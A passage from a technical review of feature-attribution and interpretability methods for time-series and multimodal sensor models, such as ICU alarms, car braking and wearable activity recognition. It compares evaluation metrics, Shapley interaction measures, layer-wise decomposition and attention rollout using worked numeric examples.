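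TIMING thus no longer satisfies completeness, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. Its scores can rank cells, but a nurse can't read them as shares of the risk.

### Does plain IG beat the newer methods?

Jang and colleagues also argue that the usual tests have undervalued IG. Many tests remove all the top-ranked cells at once and measure how far the output moves. Suppose a model's output is 10 and four cells contribute +3, −3, +1 and +1. A method that correctly ranks the +3 and −3 cells highest gets no credit, because removing both leaves the output at 10. A worse method that ranks the two +1 cells highest scores better, because removing them moves the output to 8.

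Their alternative, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes the cells one by one and adds up the size of every step:

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl\|F(x_k^{\uparrow})-F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\bigr\|_1$$

$F$ is the list of class probabilities and $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the series without its $k$ top-ranked cells. In the example, removing cells in the correct order moves the output from 10 to 7 and back to 10, for a score of 6, while the worse ranking scores 2. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), removes the lowest-ranked cells first, so lower totals are better.

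The cancelling showed up in a test on MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database, where a model predicted death in hospital. The researchers masked 10% of the cells and counted how often the predicted class was unchanged. When they ranked cells by the size of their IG scores alone, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same. When they kept the signs, so that all the masked cells pushed the prediction the same way, only 85.5% did. Keeping the signs moved IG from behind Extrmask, a newer mask-based method with 93.0%, to ahead of it, though the attributions were the same.

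CPD then gives a ranking very different from the one Leung and colleagues found. Both studies used MIMIC-III, prediction of death and a small recurrent network, although their data preparation differed slightly. The second column shows the fall in AUC, a measure of how well the model separates patients who die from those who survive. In both tests, 50 top-ranked cells per patient are removed and higher is better:

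| Method | Fall in AUC (Leung and colleagues) | CPD (Jang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 0.099 | 0.020 |
| Dynamask | 0.082 | 0.052 |
| FIT | 0.073 | 0.015 |
| IG | 0.020 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | not tested | 0.366 |

Much of the reversal probably arises because the two measures remove cells differently. For the AUC results, Leung and colleagues replaced the chosen reading and every later reading of that variable with the last value before the chosen one. This hides 44 values if the chosen reading is from hour 5 of 48, but only one if it is from hour 48. IG tends to pick recent readings in this network, so it does worse on this test. CPD removes only the chosen cell, which favours IG over a method that marks the start of a long change.

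Leung and colleagues recognised this bias and tried two other rules, one of which hides about the same number of values for every method. WinIT stayed first under all three rules, but the order of the other methods changed. WinIT's lead over Dynamask was small on one measure. With 50 readings chosen, the average change in the prediction was 0.079 for WinIT and 0.076 for Dynamask, with a standard deviation of 0.004 for each.

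CPD can also mislead, because it adds up changes in the prediction even when they cancel out. If replacing one reading creates an artificial spike that raises the risk by 0.3, and replacing its neighbour removes the spike, CPD counts 0.6 although replacing both had no net effect. Removing readings in random order would show how much of a score comes from such artefacts, but the main comparisons don't include this test. CPP offers some protection, since artefacts would inflate it too. Jang and colleagues report that removing the readings ranked lowest by mask-based methods still changed the predictions considerably.

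IG with a zero baseline also has an advantage when the test fills removed cells with zeros, because each score already estimates the effect of changing a cell to zero. In a test on MIMIC-III with 10% of cells removed, IG's CPD was 0.549 when the cells were filled with zeros and 0.243 when they were filled with averages. IG still scored well above Extrmask (0.154) with averages, so its advantage over the mask-based methods doesn't depend on the zeros. TIMING's CPD fell from 0.597 to 0.250, which is level with GradSHAP, an older method that averages gradients between baselines and the input. Most of TIMING's improvement over IG on this dataset therefore came from filling with zeros. TIMING had a much larger lead on simulated boiler data, where it scored 1.259 with averages and IG scored 0.759.

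Older measures in the same paper rank the methods in yet another order. One measures how much the model's confidence falls when 20% of the cells are removed at once. Extrmask did best by far on it, scoring 23.4 against 0.4 for TIMING and 0.1 for IG. Cancelling may explain part of that gap, but Jang and colleagues don't show that it explains all of it.

Tests on synthetic data don't settle whether these methods do better, because the definition of a correct attribution has changed over the years. Tonekaboni and colleagues created a dataset in which the relevant variable switches over time, and expected a method to score that variable highly at the moments of change. FIT beat IG by 0.159 to 0.045. Jang and colleagues followed a later version in which the correct answer includes the relevant variable at every time step. On their measure of precision, IG beat FIT by 0.918 to 0.522. The measures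 differ somewhat, but a method designed to find changes will naturally do worse when it is also expected to identify the relevant variable between them.

So the designers' tests tend to favour their own methods, usually because the method and the test define an important reading in the same way. An engineer choosing between methods could run both kinds of removal on the model and compare each with removal in a random order. Removing cells with positive and negative scores separately would be enough to stop their effects from cancelling. That only works for signed methods such as IG, since FIT, WinIT and Dynamask don't show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk.

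### What the methods cost

Most of these methods add a second model or a set of choices, and both can affect the explanation:

| Method | Preparation | Reported time per explanation | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT and WinIT | train a generator | for WinIT, grows in proportion to the window | type of generator; window for WinIT |
| Dynamask | none | fits a new mask each time | share of cells to highlight; type of blur |
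| Conditional attribution | fit a VAE or UMAP to normal data | about 22 seconds (SWaT) | length of window; number of similar windows |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | measure dependence between variables once | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds (transformer data) | minimum segment length; threshold for a split |
| TIMING | none | 0.04 seconds (MIMIC-III) | number and length of segments |

The times come from different computers, models and budgets, so they are only a rough guide to scale. KernelSHAP, for example, took 18.7 seconds per window in the study by Mishra and colleagues and 0.026 seconds in *GroupSegment-SHAP* with a budget of 50. An explanation that takes 22 seconds is fast enough for an alarm that updates every five minutes, but in a car that replans several times a second it would be useful only afterwards.

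A generator also needs enough examples of the situations it fills in. Failures are rare in intensive-care data, so a generator trained on all patients learns mostly from stable ones. For a deteriorating patient, it may fill a gap with a normal blood pressure when a low one was far more likely. The resulting score would then combine the alarm model's response with the generator's error, and a doctor couldn't separate the two from the map alone.

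## Can attribution show how the sensors work together?

Regardless of how an attribution method handles time, it gives each part of the input a single number, which can't show how two sensors combine. Suppose a car's radar reading $r$ and camera reading $c$ are each 1 when the sensor reports an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and both are now 1. A braking model could multiply them, so that it brakes only if both sensors report an obstacle. It could also take their average, or compute $r+c-rc$, which is 1 if either sensor reports an obstacle.

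With a zero baseline, each of these models has an output of 1 to divide between the two sensors. The Shapley rule gives the radar ½ in all three. The product and either-suffices models follow the earlier examples of a product and of duplicate sensors, and in the averaging model the radar always adds ½. IG also gives the radar ½ in all three, because the radar's gradient along the path is $\alpha$ in the product, ½ in the average and $1-\alpha$ in the either-suffices model, and each of these averages ½. The camera gets the same shares because the two readings play the same role.

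| Model | SHAP or IG credit for each sensor | Output if the radar fails and reads 0 | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $rc$ (both needed) | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| $(r+c)/2$ (average) | ½ | 0.5 | 0 |
| $r+c-rc$ (either suffices) | ½ | 1 | −1 |

An engineer who saw only the credits would not know whether a radar failure disables the brakes or changes nothing.

### The Shapley interaction index

The last column distinguishes the three models. For two sensors, the Shapley interaction index is the output with both, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. For the product this is $1-0-0+0=1$, for the average $1-0.5-0.5+0=0$, and for the either-suffices model $1-1-1+0=-1$. A positive index means that the two sensors together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative index means that they raise it by less, often because they duplicate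 each other.

With two sensors, each sensor's Shapley value is its contribution alone plus half the interaction index. This gives 0 + ½ for the product, ½ + 0 for the average and 1 − ½ for the model in which either sensor suffices, so each sensor's credit is ½ in all three models.

With more than two sensors, the index averages the same comparison over the coalitions $S$ of the other sensors:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr]$$

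Measuring interactions between whole sensors takes little computation, because three sensors have only eight coalitions. But a car may depend on a current radar echo together with a camera image from a second ago, and an index for whole sensors can't show that. If we divide each sensor's history into ten segments, there are 30 blocks, 435 pairs of blocks and about a billion coalitions. If we use 1,000 individual cells instead, there are 499,500 pairs.

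Researchers have tried finer units mainly for models that combine images and text. *MultiSHAP* (2025) samples coalitions to estimate an interaction index for every pair of image patch and word, and reports how often positive interactions outweigh negative ones. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) use a related index with different weights in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* to capture the interactions that ordinary heat maps leave out.

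### One percentage for a whole model

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, turn the index into a score called InterSHAP, the share of a model's behaviour that comes from interactions between modalities. They give half of each pair's index to each sensor, so $\phi_{ij}=I_{ij}/2$. What remains of a sensor's Shapley value after subtracting these halves is its own effect, $\phi_{ii}$. They average each quantity over the dataset and drop the signs:

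$$\text{InterSHAP}=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}|\bar\phi_{ij}|}{\sum_{i,j}|\bar\phi_{ij}|}$$

For a single prediction by each of the braking models, this gives 100% for the product, 0% for the average and 33% for the either-suffices model. The 33% is ambiguous without its sign, because a model that computes $(r+c+rc)/3$ also scores 33%. If the radar fails, that model's output falls to ⅓, while the either-suffices model still brakes fully.

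InterSHAP also loses information because it averages the interactions before dropping their signs. Suppose a car needs both sensors at night but either one is enough by day, and half of the data were recorded at night. The positive and negative interactions cancel, so InterSHAP is 0%. Wenderoth and colleagues regard such cancelling as protection against inflated scores, but they also offer a local version that scores each prediction separately, and those scores would average 67% in this example.

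InterSHAP was tested on synthetic data with about 100 features per modality. A trained network scored 0.2% when one modality contained all the information, and 98.0% when the correct answer depended on a combination of two modalities and neither was informative alone. The score fell to 88.8% with three modalities and 64.1% with four. The formula may explain part of this fall, because it covers only pairs. We calculate that a product of three readings, all equal to 1, scores 75% and a product of four scores 67%, even though no reading has any effect without the others.

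A network trained on data with no useful information scored 57.8%. Wenderoth and colleagues point out that the score describes what a model does, whether or not its predictions are right. So a high score isn't evidence that combining the sensors improved anything.

*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) measured how much models that predict survival from a type of brain tumour rely on interactions between microscope images of tissue and measurements of gene activity. The study compared four fusion designs using data from 575 patients. The chance of ranking two patients correctly ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, but interactions made up only 3.0% to 4.8% of the models' behaviour, and the least accurate model had the highest share. Even a design that multiplies image features by gene features had a share of 3.7%.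 Better accuracy from a second modality is therefore not evidence that the model uses the two in combination. The researchers caution that separately trained encoders may have removed interactions before fusion.

These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The formula that Swift and colleagues print has each modality's full Shapley value in its denominator, and that value already includes half the interaction. The formula gives 33% for both the product and the either-suffices model, so it doesn't distinguish them.

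Interaction scores also depend on the values used to replace a missing modality. For one of the designs, Swift and colleagues measured interactions of 3.03% when they used the modality's average features and 3.51% when they used another patient's features. When they used zeros, the figure was 12.13%, probably because zeros were unlike anything in the model's training data. A high interaction score may therefore result from the masking.

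Other researchers now use InterSHAP to judge training methods. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a training objective rewarding synergy raised InterSHAP from 1.34% to 2.54% on MIMIC hospital data. *MSCR* (2026) uses the score similarly. But if the signs of the interaction values are dropped, a higher score could mean either that the model combines its inputs better or only that their effects overlap more.

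An older approach measures whether interactions improve accuracy. EMAP, from *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020), replaces a model with its additive part, one function of the first modality plus one of the second. If this version is as accurate as the original, the interactions didn't help. The paper recommends also reporting the best single-modality models and the best additive model. *MultiViz* (2022) proposes a measure for single predictions that takes less compute, the square of the rate at which the gradient for one input changes with the other input. Squaring again removes the sign. The measure is also zero almost everywhere for a network that takes the larger of two readings, even though those readings interact.

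### Redundancy and synergy in bits

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, measure how much information the sensors provide about an outcome $Y$, which can be the true label or the model's prediction. They divide the total into redundancy $R$, which both sensors provide, the unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$ that only one provides, and synergy $S$, which appears only when both are known:

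$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

The synergy is the actual total minus the smallest total among all joint distributions that keep each sensor's own relationship with the outcome. These distributions may pair the two sensors differently.

Despite their names, redundancy and synergy measured in bits don't show whether a model needs both sensors to report an obstacle or only one. For two independent readings that are equally often 0 or 1, Liang and colleagues report 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy under either rule. The values match because swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns one rule into the other, and information doesn't depend on labels. A single 0 settles the outcome under the first rule just as a single 1 does under the second, so the two are equally informative when averaged over all inputs. But if the radar fails by always reading 0, a car that needs both sensors will miss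 every obstacle, while a car that needs only one can still detect obstacles with its other sensor.

For the averaging model, the same definition gives 0.5 bits of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, which is twice the synergy for the product. The interaction index was 0 because the two effects add up, but the synergy is high because one reading alone never determines whether the output is 0, 0.5 or 1. Information decomposition can therefore help a designer judge whether a second sensor adds information about a task, but it doesn't show what a particular prediction would be without that sensor.

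### Splitting the network by sensor

Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition (LMD) tries to follow each sensor's contribution through the network itself. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, developed it for driving models that detect vehicles on a map of the scene from above. It works in three steps:

1. Run the model on the real input and store what each nonlinear step does. A very common one is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero, so LMD stores whether it was on or off. For other activations it stores the ratio of output to input, and for some normalisation layers it stores the scale.
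2. Freeze the network by replacing each of these steps with the stored behaviour. The frozen network is linear and still gives the original output for this input.
3. Send the camera features, the radar features and the network's built-in constants through the frozen network separately. The three results add up to the original output.

The built-in constants produce what Park and colleagues call the bias part. In their tests, the split begins at the fusion layer, so it doesn't explain how the camera's encoder turned pixels into features.

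We can try the method on the braking models by writing them as small ReLU networks. Both readings are again 1:

| Model | Network | Camera part | Radar part | Bias part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | $\mathrm{ReLU}(r+c-1)$ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | $(r+c)/2$ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Either suffices | $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-r-c)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

LMD gives three different results where SHAP and IG gave one. If we subtract the radar part from the output of 1, we also get the correct outputs after a radar failure: 0, 0.5 and 1.

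But this success depends on how the network computes its output. The network $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r+c-1.5)$ is another both-needed model, with the same outputs for every combination of 0 and 1. When both sensors read 1, its camera and radar parts are 2 each, and its bias part is −3. Subtracting the radar part predicts an output of −1, but the real output is 0 because the ReLU switches off when the radar reads 0. The prediction misses this because it keeps the ReLU frozen on.

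In a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, the part LMD assigns to each sensor equals that sensor's features multiplied by the model's gradient at the actual input. LMD then has the weakness that led Sundararajan and colleagues to develop IG. In the either-suffices network, the output has reached its maximum, so the gradients are zero and neither sensor gets any credit.

### A test the camera part could not fail

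Park and colleagues tested LMD on nuScenes, a set of driving scenes recorded with six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR. They replaced a scene's radar data with that of an unrelated scene and kept the camera images. They expected the radar part to change and the camera part to stay the same. The correlation between the old and new parts was 0.05 for radar and 1.00 for camera. When they replaced the camera images instead, the correlation was 0.15 for camera and 1.00 for radar.

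The 1.00 was certain in advance because Park and colleagues froze the network on the original scene and used the same frozen network after the swap. In a linear network with fixed settings, the camera part depends only on the camera features, which hadn't changed. A program that ignored the model and returned the average brightness of the camera images as the "camera part" would also score 1.00. The 1.00 confirms that the method separates the sensors as designed, and the 0.05 shows that the radar part responds to the radar data. Neither figure shows that the parts match how the real network uses the sensors.

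In a similar test, the correlation for the camera's SHAP scores was about 0.69 after the radar swap. A combined method, which uses SHAP to divide LMD's bias part between the sensors, reached 0.94. Park and colleagues treat the higher correlation as better, but it is better only if the sensors don't interact. In the product model, changing the radar reading from 1 to 0 should reduce the camera's Shapley value from ½ to 0, because the camera can no longer make the car brake. In the averaging model, the camera's value should stay at ½. So SHAP's lower correlation might reflect a real interaction, side effects of unrealistic inputs, or both.

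A test of faithfulness would have to use the original network. Someone could remove the radar data, rerun the model and check whether the predicted vehicles fade where LMD shows a large radar part. They could also freeze the network again after the swap and measure how much the camera part changes. If it changed a lot, the model's use of the camera would depend on the radar.

LMD puts interactions in the bias part, along with the effects of true constants. Park and colleagues found that this part shows "a certain degree of perceptual capability", and their pictures show vehicles in it although no sensor data pass through the frozen network. The constants follow the stored on and off settings, which came from the camera and radar together. So a vehicle can appear on the map with much of its evidence assigned to neither sensor. The main pictures don't show how much, because each is scaled to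 its own maximum, so their brightness can't be compared.

The attention layers in transformers multiply features together, and some of these products combine a camera feature with a radar feature. LMD puts these products in the bias part too. If an attention layer computed $rc$, both sensors would get 0 and the bias part would get 1, the same result as for the either-suffices network above. This problem doesn't show up in the test score, because the camera part of a driving model with attention layers again had a correlation of 1.00 after the radar swap. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these products need more study.

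LMD has the advantage of needing only two passes through the model, while exact Shapley values need $2^M$ runs for $M$ sensors. With two sensors, however, that is only four runs, which are also enough to compute the interaction index.

### Removing whole groups of sensors

Removing a sensor from the original model is a more direct way to find out whether a prediction depends on it. *Multi-Method Explainability for Multi-Sensor Wearable HAR* (2026), a study that has not yet gone through peer review, compares such removals with IG and a sampled form of Shapley values. Ten volunteers wore sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle while they performed 12 activities. The researchers trained an LSTM on eight of the volunteers, and it classified 98.2% of ten-second windows from the other two correctly. They then set one group of sensor channels at a time to zero, without retraining:

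| Sensor group | Accuracy lost when removed (percentage points) | Share of total IG attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle magnetometer | 47.1 | 1.4% |
| Wrist accelerometer | 15.8 | 48.6% |
| Ankle accelerometer | 15.2 | 18.2% |
| Wrist magnetometer | 10.5 | 1.1% |
| Chest accelerometer | 10.1 | 22.2% |
| Wrist gyroscope | 3.8 | 3.6% |
| Chest ECG | 0.0 | 0.6% |
| Ankle gyroscope | −0.2 | 4.3% |

The ankle magnetometer, which measures the magnetic field around it, is by far the most important group in the removal test but one of the least important according to IG. Shapley sampling also ranks the magnetometers near the bottom. The abstract emphasises that the methods agree, and IG and Shapley sampling largely do, but their ranking would lead a designer to discard the sensor whose removal harms this model's performance most. The study later discusses this discrepancy and advises keeping the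 ankle magnetometer where failing to detect running or jogging could be dangerous.

Its explanation is that the magnetometer acts as a gate, with a small average effect but a severe loss of performance when it is removed. A simple gate doesn't fit the numbers very well. If the magnetometer multiplied the signal from the other sensors, SHAP and IG would each give it half the credit, as they do in the product model.

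Differences in measurement may explain more. The accuracy losses come from 1,351 windows and are concentrated in a few activities. Without the ankle magnetometer, accuracy fell by nearly 100 percentage points for jogging, 77 for running and 42 for climbing stairs. The global IG ranking comes from only 16 windows, just over one per activity, while the Shapley ranking used 32 windows and 20 random orders. The IG ranking also sums the attributions' absolute values, so an accelerometer whose readings alternately raise and lower the output can get a large total even though its effects cancel.

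The removal test also has weaknesses. Because the researchers had rescaled each channel to an average of zero, "removing" the magnetometer replaces its readings with their average for ten seconds. That may be unlike any real jog, so some of the 47 points may be due to an unfamiliar input. The choice of replacement values can greatly affect the result. In *Making AI trustworthy in multimodal and healthcare scenarios*, Cordelli, Guarrasi and colleagues (2023) disturbed the time points that IG had marked as important for a car-crash detector. When they replaced readings with zeros, performance fell by 58.2%, compared with 0.7% for random time points. When they swapped readings instead, the drops were almost the same, at 15.2% and 14.3%.

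Someone could repeat the wearable test with magnetometer readings from another volunteer doing the same activity, and then from one doing a different activity. If accuracy fell only in the second case, the loss would be due to missing information about the movement. If it also fell in the first, the model might depend on something specific to the recording, such as the direction people ran.

Removing one group at a time also can't reveal redundancy between groups. Accuracy rose slightly without the ankle gyroscope, but that could be because the ankle accelerometer provides the same information. Removing both would show whether the gyroscope is useless or a backup, which matters if the accelerometer fails. Eight groups form only 256 combinations, including 28 pairs, so the researchers could have tested every combination on all 1,351 windows with about 346,000 predictions. The same predictions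 would give an interaction index for every pair.

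## Do attention weights show what the model used?

A transformer computes attention weights as it runs, and these look like an explanation. At each layer, the model updates every element of the input by mixing in information from the others, and the weights are the proportions of that mix. An element can be an hour of vital signs, a camera image or a radar echo, so one list of weights can cover both time and sensors.

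### How attention mixes readings

The network turns each element $j$ into three lists of numbers: a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It compares the query of one element with the keys of all the elements to set the weights, and then adds up the values in those proportions:

$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the new content for element $i$, $a_{ij}$ is the weight element $i$ gives to element $j$, and $d$ is the length of a key. If the comparison scores are 1.39 for a radar echo and 0 for a camera image, their exponentials are about 4 and 1, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

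People read attention weights as an explanation because the weights are never negative and always add up to 1, like shares of credit. The model also computes them already, so they require no extra runs, and nobody has to choose a baseline.

An input's contribution to the attention output is its weight multiplied by its value. Suppose the radar has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, while the camera has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 1. The radar contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the camera contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the camera supplies 71% of the result with 20% of the attention. Real values are long lists of numbers, so one correction is to multiply each weight by the overall magnitude of its value. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, credits this idea to Kobayashi and colleagues. The correction doesn't show whether later layers use what the value contains.

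Another correction multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In the radar example the gradients are the values, so this gives 0.08 and 0.2 again. Serrano and Smith tested this correction in 2019 by removing words from a text in order of importance and recording how soon the model's decision flipped. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), rankings that included the gradient predicted the words' importance better than rankings based on the weights alone.

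Neither correction accounts for how the attention weights are computed. If the query is computed from the radar reading, the radar affects how much weight the camera gets. This is one way the model multiplies signals from two sensors together, producing terms that Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition could not divide between the sensors.

Attention weights also can't always compare one sensor with another, because they add up to 1 over only the elements being attended to. In self-attention, those elements all belong to one sequence, which may include several sensors. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sensor and the keys and values from another. If camera elements attend only to radar elements, the weights on the radar add up to 1 even if every radar value is zero. Those weights can rank the radar echoes, but they can't compare the radar with the camera.

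### Several layers and a skip connection

From the second layer on, each element is already a mixture of inputs. For example, a two-layer model might take its output from the radar's position. In layer 1, this position takes 0.6 from the radar and 0.4 from the camera, while the camera's position takes 0.2 from the radar and 0.8 from the camera. In layer 2, the radar's position takes 0.9 from itself and 0.1 from the camera's position. Someone who looks only at the last layer would put the camera's share at 10%. But the "radar" element entering layer 2 is 40% camera, so the camera's full share is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 44%.

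That figure leaves out the skip connection, which adds an element's old content to the result of the attention step. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to account for both effects. Rollout averages the weights over a layer's heads (attention calculations that run in parallel), gives half the weight to the skip connection, and multiplies the layers together:

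$$R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)},\qquad \hat A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12 A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12 I$$

$A^{(\ell)}$ is the table of weights in layer $\ell$, and $I$ is the table in which each element keeps only its own content. In the example, the radar's position now takes 0.2 from the camera in layer 1 and 0.05 from the camera's position in layer 2. The camera's share becomes 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 23.5%.

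Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded the effect on the prediction. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for the raw weights in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. The raw weights in the first layer did almost as well, at 0.69, probably because information from different words had not yet mixed. On a second model, which judges whether a film review is positive, all the correlations were poor. For example, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

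So rollout can help a lot or hardly at all, and its assumptions may be the reason. It still leaves out the value vectors, and it gives the skip connection exactly half the weight, although the attention step may add a great deal to an element or almost nothing.

Rollout has a further problem in models that can't look ahead, such as the intensive-care alarm, where each position can attend only to current and earlier readings. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the start of the sequence unless someone corrects for it. For example, if every position in a six-layer model spreads its attention evenly over the readings it can see, rollout at the last of three positions gives 73% to the first reading, 18% to the second and 9% to the latest. A doctor might conclude that the alarm depends on old data, even though these percentages come only from the rule against looking ahead.

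A related effect occurs without that rule. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure how much rollout still distinguishes between positions with

$$\kappa(R)=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j|R_{ij}-R_{kj}|$$

which is 0 when every position has the same list of shares. In their transformers, which estimate a person's age from blood chemistry and similar measurements, $\kappa$ fell with depth. The maps for different positions therefore became more alike. Trained and untrained networks had different lists, so rollout does respond to training. But its full ranking of the variables agreed only weakly with an approximation to SHAP, although there was some agreement near the top. Biccari and colleagues present rollout as a description of how attention spreads through the network and say that it isn't a faithful attribution.

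Rollout also estimates each element's contribution regardless of which class the model favours (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026). A bearing monitor that chooses between "warning" and "failure" would have the same rollout map for both, and a driving model would have the same map for its speed and its steering.

### The dispute of 2019

Researchers first debated whether attention explains predictions in simpler models, where an LSTM reads a text and a single attention layer averages its states. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed that attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that very different weights should lead to a different prediction. If very different weights lead to the same prediction, a reader has no reason to prefer the ones the model produced.

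The weights largely failed both tests. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the average agreement between attention and gradients was 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTMs, depending on the dataset. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, agreement rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that much of the problem is that LSTMs combine information from different time steps. An LSTM's state at 3 p.m. may include information about a drop in blood pressure at 2 p.m., so a high weight on the 3 p.m. state doesn't necessarily mean the model relied on the 3 p.m. reading.

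For the second requirement, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to the word "waste". They found other weights that moved the attention to "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. The clearest exception came from hospital discharge summaries. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

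Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second experiment. A trained part of the model computes the weights, and the rest of the model learns to work with it. Overwriting the weights by hand, separately for each text, doesn't show that any real model would produce the new weights. They also argued that attention offers one explanation among several, and that finding another doesn't make it false.

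Their alternative tests are useful well beyond text. The simplest is to make all the attention weights equal and retrain the model. On news articles, the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was hardly needed there and its weights can't explain much. On the diabetes summaries, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They also trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions with attention as different as possible. One such model scored 0.905 on film reviews, against 0.902 for the original. The average difference between their attention weights was 0.615 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. The researchers then gave each set of weights to a small network that sees every word in isolation:

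| Weights given to the small network | F1 on film reviews |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.905 |
| From the imitating model | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training puts something meaningful into attention. The table supports that, but it shows only that the weights mark informative words, not that the LSTM relied on them. The imitating model shows that a highly accurate model can have a very misleading attention map. Nobody would normally train a model that way, so there is good reason to trust ordinary weights somewhat more than Jain and Wallace did, but the test is still necessary. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that their results should give pause to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

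### What later studies did with attention

Attention maps remained common after the dispute, and many of the 55 studies that Kibria and colleagues reviewed went against the warnings in the work on rollout. Several averaged the heads in the last layer alone, including one on predicting heart failure from medical records. In others, such as a study of depression in patient records, the method of combining the heads isn't reported. The choice of method can greatly change the explanation. If one head gives the radar a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the radar scores 0.5 with the average and 0.9 with the maximum.

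Kibria and colleagues also found that most work on explanation focuses on self-attention. Researchers have studied skip connections and cross-attention less, though skip connections carry a large part of the information and cross-attention combines information from different modalities. The review covers mainly images and text, so it can't show how often attention maps are misleading for vibration or blood pressure data.

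### T-MoXAI tested time, not attention

In T-MoXAI, Inha and colleagues use Shapley values to rank the visits, then use attention weights to score the ultrasound image and the clinical values within each important visit. Each modality's score is the average weight it receives from the output position over four layers and eight heads. This average leaves out the value vectors, the skip connections and the mixing in earlier layers.

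Training also affects the weights directly. The researchers added a term that rewards spread-out attention, to prevent the model from focusing on a single dominant input. A model that doesn't need the ultrasound could still give it a fair share of the attention but learn a value near zero for it, like the radar with a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1. A balanced attention chart could therefore be partly a result of the added term.

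The faithfulness test covers only the ranking of visits. In an adaptation of ROAR, masking the three top-ranked visits reduced the fertility model's AUC by 0.042, while masking three random visits reduced it by 0.027. The original AUC was 0.660, only 0.160 above the chance level of 0.5. The 0.015 difference between the two reductions is small, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. With 15% of the 1,502 records set aside for testing, the test set had at most about 225 cases, including about 52 successes. By a standard formula, an AUC from so few cases has a standard error of about 0.045. Comparing two maskings of the same patients is less noisy, but the difference could still easily be due to chance.

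The test may also have been harder to pass than it needed to be, because the two maskings presumably remove the same visits for any patient with three or fewer. The wheat result is more convincing, since masking the top three time points increased the squared error by 0.112, compared with 0.018 for random ones.

The only evidence about modalities comes from separately trained models. For wheat, images alone explained 0.8% of the variation in yield, plant measurements alone 23.5%, and both together 26.5%. For fertility treatment, the AUC was 0.631 with ultrasound alone and 0.601 with clinical values alone. These results measure how well a model trained on each input can predict the outcome, but not how much the combined model relied on that input at a particular visit. Inha and colleagues already have a way to mask a whole visit. They could test individual modalities, which they left out,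 by masking only the ultrasound within a visit and comparing the change in the output with the ultrasound's attention score.

### A gate that seemed to favour the weaker sensor

Kang (2025), in *Trustworthy Equipment Monitoring via Cascaded Anomaly Detection and Thermal Localization*, used internal weights to diagnose a fault in the model itself. The bearing monitor in this study reads eight sensors, including temperature, humidity and airborne particles, once a second for 20 seconds. It also receives an image from a thermal camera, and it classifies the bearing as normal, pre-warning, warning or failure. The fusion model ends in a gate, a learned number $g$ between 0 and 1 that mixes a thermal vector $c'_t$ with a sensor vector $c'_s$:

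$$c_{\text{fused}}=g\,c'_t+(1-g)\,c'_s$$

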